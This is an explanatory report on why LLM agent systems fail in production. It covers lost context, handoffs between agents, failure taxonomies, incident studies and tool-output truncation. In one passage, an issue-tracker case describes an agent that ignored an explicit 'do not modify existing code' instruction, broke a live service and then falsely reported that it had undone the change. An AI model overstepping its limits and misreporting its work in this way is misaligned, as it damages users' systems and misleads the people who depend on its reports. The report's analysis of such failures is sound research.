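# Root causes of production incidents in LLM agent systems: coordination failures and lost context

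## How agent systems pass work and information along

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that repeatedly chooses an action, calls a tool such as a web search or a database query, and reads the result until the task ends. Companies and individuals now run single agents and teams of agents on live email, code, customer records and infrastructure. Some failures in these systems begin with a wrong answer from the model. In others, an instruction, finding or error message is lost or changed before it reaches the agent that needs it, or several agents act on conflicting information about the same work. Finding the cause of this second kind of failure requires knowing something about how information normally moves through the system.

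### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps followed by Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The harness, the code around the model, combines the user's request with a set of instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message and no tool call, and it can make hundreds of tool calls before then.

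The context is the text that goes into the model at one step. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines it as the input sequence of tokens (word fragments) for a single run of the model. The context window is the hard limit on its length. Apart from what the model learned in training, the context is all the information it has about the task. Codex's requests, for example, are stateless. OpenAI's server does not keep the conversation between requests, so the harness resends the instructions, the tool descriptions and the history every time. An email in an inbox, a row in a database or a sentence in another agent's conversation has no effect on the model's next step until a harness copies it into the context.

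Much of the context comes from sources other than the user. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a description of the agent's file and network permissions, any instructions from the developer, instructions from several files, and the current folder and command shell.

Larger systems add an orchestrator, a program or an agent that divides the work among agents, schedules them, and retries or stops them. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) is a study of a production platform that builds software from a statement of requirements. The platform turns the statement into tasks, works out their dependencies, and takes each task through test design, implementation and checking. It schedules the tasks by fixed rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model can do the scheduling. According to Anthropic's documentation, the main agent decides when to start subagents and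 how many, and a subagent can start subagents of its own.

### Five routes for information

A tool result reaches the model only through the harness. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) divide this process into steps: the harness converts the result to text, fits the text to a length limit, and keeps or drops it in later turns. Text beyond the limit is lost, and if the cut falls in the middle of structured data, the remaining fragment no longer parses. Only some harnesses add a notice that they have shortened the text. The run log is little help in finding the loss because it records what the harness delivered to the model, not what the tool produced.

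The conversation history carries information from one turn to the next. Codex adds new items at the end and leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the server can reuse its previous computation. If the user switches to another folder or approval mode mid-conversation, Codex appends a message with the new setting and leaves the old one in the context. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter summary (compaction), which can omit details.

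A new session does not include the previous conversation unless someone carries it over. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on Claude Code, each query opens a new session by default, so a developer who wants continuity has to save the session's identifier and pass it back. The other common method is to have the agent keep notes. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 Anthropic engineering post, describes agents that write to files outside the context window and read them back later. One agent that played Pokémon kept tallies this way over thousands of game steps and carried on after its context was reset. Anything the agent leaves out of its notes is lost when the session ends or the context resets, and the notes may be out of date within days. Claude Code also loads standing instruction files, not written for the current task, into the context at the start of a session.

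How much information one agent passes to another depends on the design, and two widely available toolkits have opposite defaults. A Claude Code subagent normally starts without any of the main agent's conversation. It has its own instructions and a prompt that the main agent writes, so that prompt has to include any file paths, error messages and earlier decisions the subagent needs. Only the subagent's final message returns to the main agent. Anthropic says such a summary is usually 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, after work that may have used tens of thousands. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a design in which the receiving agent takes over the conversation and sees its full history, unless the developer installs a filter, such as one that removes every tool call. OpenAI uses the word "handoff" only for this arrangement. In the wider sense, a handoff is any point where one agent, session or person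 passes unfinished work to another, and both toolkits have them.

The harness can also add text to these messages. When a subagent's report contains text that imitates one of Claude Code's control tags, Claude Code escapes the tag with a backslash and puts a warning line at the top of the report, without deleting or rewording anything.

The person at the end of the chain usually reads a message and not the work behind it. Claude Code's main agent may summarise a subagent's report before the user sees it, so a finding can be shortened twice. The message can also contain a claim that nothing outside it supports. Anthropic's January 2026 guidance on evaluating agents gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". The booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database, but the loop ends with the agent's message either way.

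### A constructed example: the refund service

The refund service described here is a hypothetical example. It divides the work among an intake agent, a policy agent and a payment agent, much like the customer-support app in OpenAI's documentation. A small orchestrator program starts the agents in that order, each in a fresh session, and carries over only the final message from each session to the next.

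On 10 November a customer writes: "Order 48213. One of the two lamps arrived broken and I'd like my money back for it. I have closed the card I paid with, so please give me store credit." The table lists all the text each agent receives from outside.

| | Intake agent | Policy agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | "Read the customer's request, look up the order, and write a case note for the policy agent." | "Decide refund requests. Refund the price of a damaged item if the customer reports it within 30 days of delivery. Refer claims above $200 to a person." | "Issue each approved refund once. Then write a short confirmation to the customer." |
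| Tool description | "look_up_order: takes an order number; returns items, prices, delivery date and payment method." | None | "issue_refund: takes an order number, an amount and a method, card or credit. The default is card." |
| Starting message | The customer's message, in full | "Order 48213, delivered 2 November. Two lamps at $40 each. On 10 November the customer reported one broken and asked for store credit, because the card on the order is closed." | "Approved: refund $40 on order 48213 for one damaged lamp. Pay as store credit, because the card on the order is closed." |
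| Tool result | "Order 48213: 2 desk lamps, $40.00 each. Delivered 2 November. Paid by card ending 7731." | None | "Refund R-552: $40.00, credit, completed." |

The intake agent's model runs twice. The first run produces the call to look_up_order. The harness adds that call and its result to the context for the second run, in which the model writes the case note. This note becomes the policy agent's starting message. The policy agent needs one run, and its decision becomes the payment agent's starting message. The payment agent needs two runs and ends with a message to the customer: "We have refunded $40 for one lamp on order 48213 as store credit. Your reference is R-552." The amount and method are correct, and the credit is in the customer's account.

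The policy agent never receives the customer's own words. The payment agent doesn't receive them either, and it also lacks the order record and the refund rules. Its only basis for choosing credit over card is a sentence that the intake agent wrote and the policy agent repeated. Under OpenAI's default, the payment agent would also have had the customer's message and the order record in its context. One reason designers pass on less is that, according to Anthropic, models recall information from their context less accurately as the context grows.

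A trace is the recorded sequence of model inputs, outputs and tool calls in one run. A complete trace of this refund would hold five model runs and two tool calls, with the exact text that went into each.

### Bugs, failed runs and incidents

A production incident is a failure in a live system that harmed users, data or service, or that required someone to intervene. A postmortem is the written analysis that follows. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large services, lists the usual occasions for writing one: an outage or degradation that users notice, any loss of data, intervention by the on-call engineer, a slow resolution, or a monitoring failure. The postmortem covers the impact, what people did to limit it, the root causes, and the changes that should prevent a repeat.

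As engineers use the term, an incident can have several root causes. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, from the same handbook, defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way, and Google advises repairing each one. In agent systems, the visible symptom is a poor guide to the underlying defects. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) describes an agent that keeps repeating a failed tool call. The agent may be ignoring the error message, or its request may be valid and the outside service may have changed. These two cases look alike to the user but need different repairs.

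Research on agent failures draws on three kinds of event that readers often confuse. A bug is a fault in the software, which can sit in the code for months without harming anyone. A failed benchmark run is a test task that the agent did not complete. An incident happens in a system in use and has a consequence for somebody. In the refund service, a rounding error in issue_refund would be a bug. If the policy agent approved a forbidden refund in a test suite, that would be a failed run. If a real customer received the wrong sum, that would be an incident, and it could happen without a conventional bug, with every program doing what its code specified.

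Li and colleagues took 1,196 failure episodes from 467 public issues and proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The episodes are problems that developers ran into while building and maintaining agent systems, whether or not any user was harmed. Benchmark results are a weak substitute for evidence from real use. Most benchmarks report only pass or fail, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The score may not predict how useful the agent is in practice, and it may hide dangerous actions that the agent took.

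Even studies of production systems define "incident" differently. Shaikh and colleagues count 147 incidents, defined as recorded failures of a run or a component that the operating team traced to a cause. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, counts 22 in a personal-assistant system, including only failures that reached production, escaped every automated check for a time, and ended in a full postmortem. The two totals can't be compared as failure rates.

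### Why monitoring can stay green

Google advises teams that can measure only four things about a service to choose response time, traffic, errors and saturation (how full the service is). All four can look normal while an agent does the wrong thing.

On the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, an agent responsible for verifying other agents' work made the same tool call with the same content 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call returned success, so an alarm based on the error rate would not have detected the loop. A person ended it by killing the run.

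Response time is not much better as a signal of failure. Sehgal and colleagues timed ten runs of two production coding agents and found that waiting for the model took a median of 84% of the elapsed time, so damage to a tool result on its way to the model hardly shows in the total. Saturation was also misleading in the same study. In 720 runs of a diagnostic agent, the largest prompt filled 5.75% of the context window, so capacity looked ample while the harness was discarding tool output before it reached the window. Traffic metrics count a refund of the wrong amount as one request, the same as a refund of the right amount.

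Even before agents, a system could report success and return the wrong content. Google's handbook classes such a response as an error that only end-to-end tests can detect. These tests are harder to write for agents because the right content depends on the request and the model may act differently on a second attempt. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent can finish its task without interruption and still deliver a wrong answer because of faulty reasoning.

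The system behind Wu's 22 incidents had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks of its configuration and behaviour. In one incident, an error page got into the model's context, and the user received an invented report about a crisis at a technology company while every test passed. Wu calls such cases silent failures, meaning that the error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. A person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, which had gone unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. Wu selected the incidents because they were silent, so they cannot show how common silent failures are, and they come from one system with one human operator.

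## How often coordination and context errors are the cause

Several research groups have counted the causes of failure in LLM systems, using data from benchmark runs, public issue trackers and Microsoft's internal incident records. The share of failures attributed to coordination and context errors ranges from zero in one study to more than a third in another. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted and which categories they could assign.

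### MAST: failures in benchmark runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, drew up a list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts began with 150 traces from five open-source frameworks, which are toolkits or ready-made systems for running several agents together. The experts had no fixed list of failure types. They described each fault they saw and merged similar descriptions until further traces added nothing new. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. In the final rounds their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. (Kappa is 1 when annotators agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.)

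OpenAI's o1 then did most of the labelling, covering 1,642 traces from seven frameworks on programming, mathematics and general-assistant tasks. It received the definitions, some examples and a trace, and marked the failure modes it detected. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the failures it reported. The 0.88 was for agreement among three people on 15 traces, so it doesn't measure the reliability of the labels behind the published shares.

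*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The category shares differ between versions of the paper, and the table uses the published version. Each category total is the sum of its modes.

| MAST category | Share of labels | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps 15.7%; not recognising that the task is complete 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; losing conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the assigned role 1.5% |
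| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.4% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; failing to ask for clarification 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification 9.1%; missing or incomplete verification 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% |

One run can have several labels, and the shares add up to 100%, so each is a share of all labels, not of all runs.

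The modes that involve passing information (lost history, restarted conversations, unasked questions, withheld information and ignored input) together make up 14.6% of the labels. The largest mode under inter-agent misalignment is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen without a second agent.

The failure modes can also be hard to tell apart. In one trace, an agent operating a phone app knew what format a username needed but did not tell the supervising agent. The supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues use this trace as an example of withheld information, but it is also an example of failing to ask for clarification.

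A behaviour labelled in a failed run's trace may not have caused the failure, since some of the same behaviours also appear in successful runs. In MetaGPT, a framework that simulates a software company, o1 marked disobedience to the task specification in 33.3% of successful runs and 16.7% of failed ones. Lost history, restarted conversations and withheld information appeared only in failed runs of MetaGPT and a similar system, ChatDev. They appeared in about 5% of those runs, too few to establish that they caused the failures.

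### What the trial repairs achieved

A better test of a suspected cause is to change it and run the system again. Cemri and colleagues did this on two systems, keeping the underlying model the same.

The first system was a pair of agents, built with the AG2 framework, that solve school mathematics problems. One repair rewrote the prompt and added a section on checking the answer. The other replaced the pair with a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. The researchers tested each arrangement six times on 200 problems. With GPT-4, the new prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, while the three-agent team reached 85.5%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4o, both repairs raised accuracy from 84.25% to about 89%.

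The second system was ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. The researchers noticed junior agents ending discussions before dealing with all the requirements. Their first change rewrote the roles so that only a superior could close a discussion. Their second sent the work back for revision until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review comment. On a set of 32 small programs, such as a chess game and a body-mass calculator, the success rate rose from 25% (8 programs) to 34.4% (11) with the new roles and 40.6% (13) with the review loop. On HumanEval, a standard test of short programming exercises where ChatDev already scored 89.6%, the gains were 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points.

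Because the model did not change, these trials are better evidence than the labels that system design causes some failures. They do not isolate coordination, however, since a prompt that tells an agent to check its arithmetic may help an agent working alone just as much. Most of the 32 programs still failed after both repairs, and Cemri and colleagues do not consider the improvements substantial.

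### Issue trackers

Issue trackers provide evidence closer to practice. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. A model selected 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent behaviour, and the first author read these and kept 944.

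Orchestration and execution was the largest category, with 22.0% of the 944 issues. Of these, 62 concerned coordination and handoffs, such as a subagent that could not return control to the main agent. Another 40 concerned steps that ran in the wrong order or not at all. Memory and state was the second largest category, with 14.7%, including 42 cases of lost context and 36 of inconsistent state. In one case of inconsistent state, a second agent often could not see items the first had stored.

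These shares cover only problems that the researchers had classed as multi-agent. Excluding single-agent issues raises the share of coordination problems. The selection may also have missed many relevant cases. In a random sample of 500 issues, two of the researchers found 102 that concerned multi-agent systems. At that rate, the full collection would hold about 4,700 multi-agent issues, five times as many as the study kept.

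For 57.2% of the issues, the researchers could also extract a cause from the discussion. They found no cause for the rest, sometimes because a project had automatically closed the issue for inactivity. Workflow problems made up 29.4% of the causes, followed by tool integration (11.7%) and memory (11.1%). Communication between agents accounted for 6.9%.

Li and colleagues also drew their 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, but they did not restrict their search to multi-agent systems, and their results were quite different. The most common type was the failure of an external tool or programming interface (API), at 26.3%, followed by an agent's misuse of a tool, at 14.9%. They attributed 51.7% of episodes to the agent, 47.5% to conditions outside it and 0.8% to both. They classed lost context under a capability called learning, which accounts for only 4.1% of episodes in total. Their search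 terms, which included "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool", may have favoured technical breakdowns. Li and colleagues warn against treating any of these percentages as an estimate of how common a failure is.

In the issue-tracker study closest to production incidents, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 issues about 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They confirmed 547 in which ordinary use had led to a safety failure such as deleted data, unauthorised changes or leaked credentials, and rated 326 of these high or critical in severity. The most frequent cause, at 44.6%, was "instruction prioritization failure", in which an agent pursues its main task and drops an explicit constraint.

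One developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. It then falsely reported that it had undone the change.

A report like this doesn't show whether the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context or was still there and had no effect. Only the first would be a failure of context propagation. Telling them apart would require a trace, which public issues rarely include. Al Hasan and Biswas tried to separate model failures from failures in the surrounding software in a sample of 15 incidents, and assigned nine to the model and six to the software. The 44.6% should therefore not be treated as a measure of lost context.

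Their category of contextual retrieval failure, at 19.2%, is a closer match. In one such case, an agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file instead of the production code and proposed rebuilding a login system that already worked. Reports of a related symptom, in which an agent forgets the state of the work or earlier constraints, fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. The researchers suggest that longer context windows may explain the fall, but could not confirm this because the reports do not consistently record the model version.

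### Incident records at Microsoft

Cloud providers keep systematic incident records, with severity ratings and postmortems. The two studies that use these records cover the services that run models, not the agents built on those services.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft model-serving platform from April to June 2025. The inference engine, the software that loads a model and processes requests, caused 60% of them. More than two thirds of those engine failures were timeouts or exhausted resources. Infrastructure, such as faulty machines and deployment templates, caused 20% of all incidents, model configuration 16% and operations 4%.

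*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. The symptom was slow or degraded service in 49.8% of incidents, failed deployment in 35.7%, and invalid model output in 14.5%. Software bugs caused 21.5% of incidents. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Users reported many of the invalid outputs.

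Neither result shows that coordination failures are rare. None of the four categories in Ranganathan and colleagues' scheme is for agents. A model service is also unlikely to detect such a failure. If one agent omits an instruction and a later agent sends a request without it, the service processes the request as usual and the provider records no incident.

### The counts side by side

| Study | Data | Items counted | Who assigned the labels | Labels per item | Main shares | Deployed system? |
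|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Benchmark runs of seven multi-agent frameworks | 1,642 traces | A model, checked against experts on a sample | Several | System design 44.2%, inter-agent misalignment 32.4%, verification 23.5% | No |
| Rehman and colleagues | Issue trackers of 21 multi-agent projects | 944 issues | One researcher, with review by others | One issue type; several causes allowed | Orchestration and execution 22.0%, memory and state 14.7% | Mix of development and use |
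| Li and colleagues | Issues and code changes from 229 GitHub repositories | 1,196 episodes | One main annotator, with a model as second reviewer | One | External tool or API failure 26.3%, tool misuse 14.9% | Mix of development and use |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools | 547 incidents | Three annotators | Several | Instruction prioritization 44.6%, contextual retrieval 19.2% | Yes, through users' reports |
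| Chen and colleagues | Microsoft records, 2020–2024 | Number withheld | Two researchers | One | Symptoms: degraded performance 49.8%, failed deployment 35.7%, invalid output 14.5% | Yes, but model services |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Microsoft records, April–June 2025 | 156 incidents | Five engineers | One | Inference engine 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16% | Yes, but a model service |

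The two Microsoft studies used an operator's own records of a deployed system, but they did not study agents. Al Hasan and Biswas studied agents in real use, but relied on what users chose to report. Wu's 22 incidents and Shaikh and colleagues' 147 come from operators' records of agents in production, though each set comes from a single system.

### How the counting rules change the share

The source of the data can affect the results more than the choice of categories. Li and colleagues applied the same scheme to 397 failures described in research papers. External tool and API failures made up 2.8% of those, compared with 26.3% on GitHub, while planning failures made up 8.1% in the papers and 0.7% on GitHub. Researchers who write about agents and developers who report bugs evidently notice different things, and neither group provides a random sample of failures.

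Orchestration and memory problems together make up 36.7% of the 944 issues in the study by Rehman and colleagues. That total includes feature requests (13.2%) and complaints about documentation (2.8%). Without those requests and complaints, the share rises to about 44%.

Much also depends on the person or model that assigns the labels. In one CrewAI issue, a managing agent passed structured data to a delegation tool that expected plain text. Rehman and colleagues present it first as an orchestration issue and later as a tool issue. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the agent was using the tool to give work to another agent. Li and colleagues had a second person label 150 of their GitHub episodes without seeing the first labels. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 on whether the agent or its surroundings were responsible and 0.65 on the specific failure type.

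Studies also differ in whether they allow a failure to have several causes. Al Hasan and Biswas did, so their seven causes add up to 164% of the incidents. Instruction prioritization failure contributed to 44.6% of the incidents but made up only 27% of the causes assigned. For contextual retrieval failure, the two figures are 19.2% and 12%. MAST's percentages are shares of labels, so comparing them with the 44.6% or 19.2% would exaggerate the difference between the studies.

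Researchers who assign each incident a single cause use different rules to choose it. Ranganathan and colleagues chose the cause that came first in the incident summary. Chen and colleagues chose the most prominent one. Li and colleagues preferred the point where the defect entered the system, if the evidence showed it.

The refund service from the previous section illustrates the effect. Suppose the intake agent leaves the customer's request for store credit out of its note. The payment agent then uses the default method, the card, and the bank rejects the payment because the card is closed. An engineer who summarizes events in the order they were discovered will begin with the rejected payment, so the incident would probably count as a payment problem under the first rule. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the cause would be the omission from the intake agent's note. A MAST annotator could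 mark both the withheld information and the missing check on the result.

### The claim that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination

A widely repeated claim is that about 79% of agent failures come from specification and coordination. The wording matches the first two MAST categories. Li and colleagues describe the first as specification and system-design failures, and an appendix to the published MAST paper still uses the shorter name "Specification". The two categories add up to 76.6% in the published version, so the 79% probably comes from an earlier version with different shares.

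The "specification" category covers more than unclear or disregarded instructions. Disobeying the task or the role makes up only 13.3% of the labels. Another 28.1% are repeated steps and failures to recognise that the task is complete, which may have many causes, including a weak model.

MAST also has no category for most causes outside the agents. Its developers concentrated on failures that better system design, coordination and verification could reduce. None of its 14 modes covers an expired password or an outage at an outside service, so its three categories necessarily add up to 100% of the failures it counts. When Li and colleagues matched their own failure types to MAST, 63% of their GitHub episodes fell into types with no MAST counterpart. Even if the MAST proportions applied to all the remaining 37%, specification and coordination would explain only about 28% of all the GitHub episodes.

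The percentage also depends on which models, frameworks and tasks the dataset included, not just on how agents fail in practice. ChatDev and MetaGPT supplied 760 of the 1,642 traces, and 200 of these used CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023. ChatDev received 801 failure labels in 100 runs with CodeLlama and 293 in 100 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder, a stronger model, so runs with weak models count for more in the overall shares. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories, but 1.56 times as many in verification. One AG2 system had 0.53 system-design failures per run on school mathematics and 1.19 on olympiad problems.

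Another reason benchmark traces cannot supply a rate for production incidents is that researchers choose the tasks and the number of runs, and benchmark failures, such as a faulty chess program, harm nobody. In a company, staff or software checks may stop a similar error before it reaches a customer, but a minor misunderstanding can cause a serious loss if it leads to a change in a live database. To measure the share of incidents that coordination causes, operators would have to classify every incident over a fixed period, with categories for outages and faulty tools as well as for agents. None of the six studies did this for agent systems.

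## How tool results are cut before the model reads them

Sehgal and colleagues measured how much information a system loses before it fails, which the counts of failure types in the previous section do not show. They studied an agent that reads recordings of Linux kernel activity and names the container (an isolated unit of software) responsible for a fault. The agent divides each investigation into subtasks, called workers, that each have a limited number of tool-calling turns. A later phase writes the verdict from what the workers hand over.

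### The five boundaries

Sehgal and colleagues identify five boundaries on the path from the tool to the verdict and then to the next run. At each boundary, the harness determines what passes to the next stage.

| Boundary | What happens there | Measured in this agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce to deliver | The harness turns a tool's result into text and fits it to a length limit | The harness cut 34% of results, and none of those still parsed | Destroys evidence |
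| Deliver to act | A worker acts on what it receives until its turns run out | 51% of 554 workers stopped at exactly the limit | Leaves work undone |
| Act to retain | The harness keeps recent history and drops older turns | Raising the amount kept from 80,000 to 150,000 characters took a run from 303,000 to 545,000 tokens | Raises the cost |
| Retain to transfer | A worker hands its findings to the phase that writes the verdict | 98 of the 554 workers passed on nothing | Destroys evidence |
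| Transfer to persist | Findings carry over to the next run | Nothing carries over, by design | None, since the runs were meant to be independent |

The cost figure for retention comes from a single before-and-after comparison. In other agents, dropping old turns can also remove instructions that still apply.

The 98 silent workers made up about one in six of all workers. This harness did not require workers to report their findings, so a worker could compute something useful and never hand it over. The phase that wrote the verdict couldn't distinguish such a worker from one that had searched and found nothing, so it treated both as "nothing found". The repaired harness hands over results automatically.

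### How a fixed-length cut removes a whole field

Suppose the refund service from the first section had a tool that returns a customer's orders and past refunds. The tool produces JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```
{"orders":[{"id":48213,"item":"lamp"},{"id":48377,"item":"desk"},{"id":48590,"item":"rug"}],"refunds":[{"order":48213,"amount":40}]}
```

This text is 132 characters long. If the harness keeps the first 80 characters and discards the rest, the model receives:

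```
{"orders":[{"id":48213,"item":"lamp"},{"id":48377,"item":"desk"},{"id":48590,"it
```

The model receives two complete orders and part of a third. It doesn't see the refund or any sign that the result contained a list of refunds, so an agent checking for earlier refunds could refund the lamp twice. The closing brackets are also missing, so a program can't parse the text without an error. About 60% of the characters remain, and almost all of the loss is from the refund list because the tool writes it last. If the tool wrote that list first, the refund would have survived.

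The kernel agent's harness cut tool results in the same way, at 6,000 characters. In 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and every cut result became invalid JSON. Among the cut results, one list of containers reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while another list in the same results reached it in 99.3%. The context window stayed almost empty in these runs, so there was room for longer results.

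The list that usually survived the cut showed faults that had started a new process during the recording. Faults in containers that were already running appeared only in the list that was usually cut. On two test applications, the agent diagnosed 40 to 55 out of 60 new-process faults and 0 to 24 out of 60 faults in running containers. This pattern suggests that the cut caused the wrong answers, but there are other explanations. Sehgal and colleagues at first attributed the gap to the limits of what kernel recordings can show. They also released two new analysis tools with the repair, so any later improvement could have come from the tools.

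Sehgal and colleagues tested the cut without a model by running 864 recorded results through both the old cut and a repaired one. The old cut broke every result over the limit. Tools that return lists were affected most, with half of the process listings broken but only 1% of the small summaries. In this set the cut affected 2.5% of calls, far below the 34% in the 720 runs, and the researchers do not explain the difference. At the lower rate, an engineer who inspects a few typical results could easily miss the fault.

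### What the cut cost in a controlled experiment

Sehgal and colleagues then started from a repaired agent and put the defects back, keeping the model, tools and task the same. They wrote down their predictions before each round of runs. There were six configurations:

- the repaired agent;
- the agent with the fixed-length cut;
- the same cut, with the fields in reverse order;
- the reversed order with no cut;
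- a group that reintroduced the faults at the next three boundaries one at a time;
- the agent with all the defects together.

The experiment consisted of 145 runs on recordings smaller than those in real use, with the length limit reduced to match. The researchers report detailed results for four configurations on faults that started a new process. The figures for calls, cuts, computations and yield are medians per run.

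| Configuration | Correct answers | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Fixed-length cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Cut, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Fields reversed, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 |

Yield is the number of findings the agent records divided by the number of computations it runs. It does not measure whether a finding is relevant or true. The agent recorded a median of 11 findings with or without the cut, but it ran about twice as many computations with the cut, so yield fell. Input tokens rose by only 5% with the ordinary cut and 14% with the reversed one.

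Reversing the order tested the theory that position determines what the model can find out. It moved the list containing the faulty process from the part the harness kept to the part it discarded, so Sehgal and colleagues predicted that accuracy would drop. The process did disappear from every listing the model received, yet the agent still named it in all 15 runs. The process accounted for 14% of all kernel events, so it appeared in the top rows of every sorted table the agent made, and those rows survived the cut.

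The researchers drew a narrower rule from this failed prediction: the cut produces wrong answers only if the agent has no other way to get the information. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) found the same pattern in a more artificial setting, using short generated tasks in which an agent needs a fact from an earlier turn that the harness has since dropped. A low-cost OpenAI model succeeded in 200 of 200 tasks when it could look the fact up again, and in 15 of 200 when it could not, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A small Anthropic model scored 200 and 0, because it chose no answer when it lacked the fact. These tests removed conversation turns and left individual tool results whole, so they support the rule but do not measure the effect of cutting a tool result.

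In a recording from a real deployment of 21 containers, the culprit could be identified only from the tool's listing. It was a Java service running under a processor limit. It had started before the recording and was one of five Java containers that each produced about 1.4% of kernel events, so its activity did not stand out. The listing was 33,370 characters long, and the cut to 6,000 characters left 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list, where the evidence was.

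Three earlier attempts to show that the cut reduced accuracy had failed because there was no working repaired agent to compare with. The researchers then gave the workers more turns and ran the agent on this recording again. The repaired agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs. The agent with the cut named it in none of 5, and each of those runs contained 10 to 14 broken results. The sample is small, and if the cut made no difference, all three successes would still fall among the six repaired runs about 12% of the time.

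The replays and the live runs show that the cut destroys data, and the controlled experiment shows that it makes this agent do more work. None of this evidence establishes that the cut caused the accuracy gap in the original 720 runs. All the measurements come from one harness, one model and one kind of task.

### Cutting code in other frameworks

Sehgal and colleagues read the code of current releases of seven agent frameworks to see how they cut tool output. Two had general-purpose code that cuts by position. langchain-core keeps the first 500 characters of serialized tool output, and smolagents deletes the middle of any tool result longer than 20,000 characters. Three frameworks did not cut tool output, so only the context window limited its length. One shortened only its own tracing data. The last had a component for shell commands that cuts at whole lines and adds a notice that output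 was cut.

The langchain-core result may apply less widely than it sounds. According to LangChain's documentation, *get_buffer_string*, a function that joins a message history into a single string, limits the results of tools run on a model provider's servers to 500 characters when the developer chooses the XML format. If this is the code in the survey, the limit would not affect ordinary tool results on their way to the model.

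How often a harness cuts tool results depends on its limit and on the tools. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined 600 published runs of coding agents and found truncation notices in 518 of 56,164 tool results (0.92%), though 367 of the runs contained at least one cut. Typical results were only 118 to 286 tokens long, and one of the two harnesses allowed 100,000 characters by default. The collection leaves out runs that reached their turn limit, so it may miss agents that kept rereading long logs.

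### Repairs and their limits

The repair in the kernel agent is to cut by whole records, so that every field keeps some of its contents and the result still parses. Applied to the refund example, with the same limit of 80 characters, it could deliver this:

```
{"orders":[{"id":48213,"item":"lamp"}],"refunds":[{"order":48213,"amount":40}]}
```

This method broke none of the 864 replayed results. But it still drops records, and a valid result with two orders missing may look complete.

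Users described this kind of failure in a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Tool response truncation on MCP connector responses that previously worked*. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting tools to AI applications.) One developer's tool gave ChatGPT a catalogue of search filters. ChatGPT began to receive only part of the catalogue and to build invalid search requests, even though, according to an error message, the cut fell at the end of a line. Another user's shopping agent stopped working. Nobody has checked these users' reports against logs.

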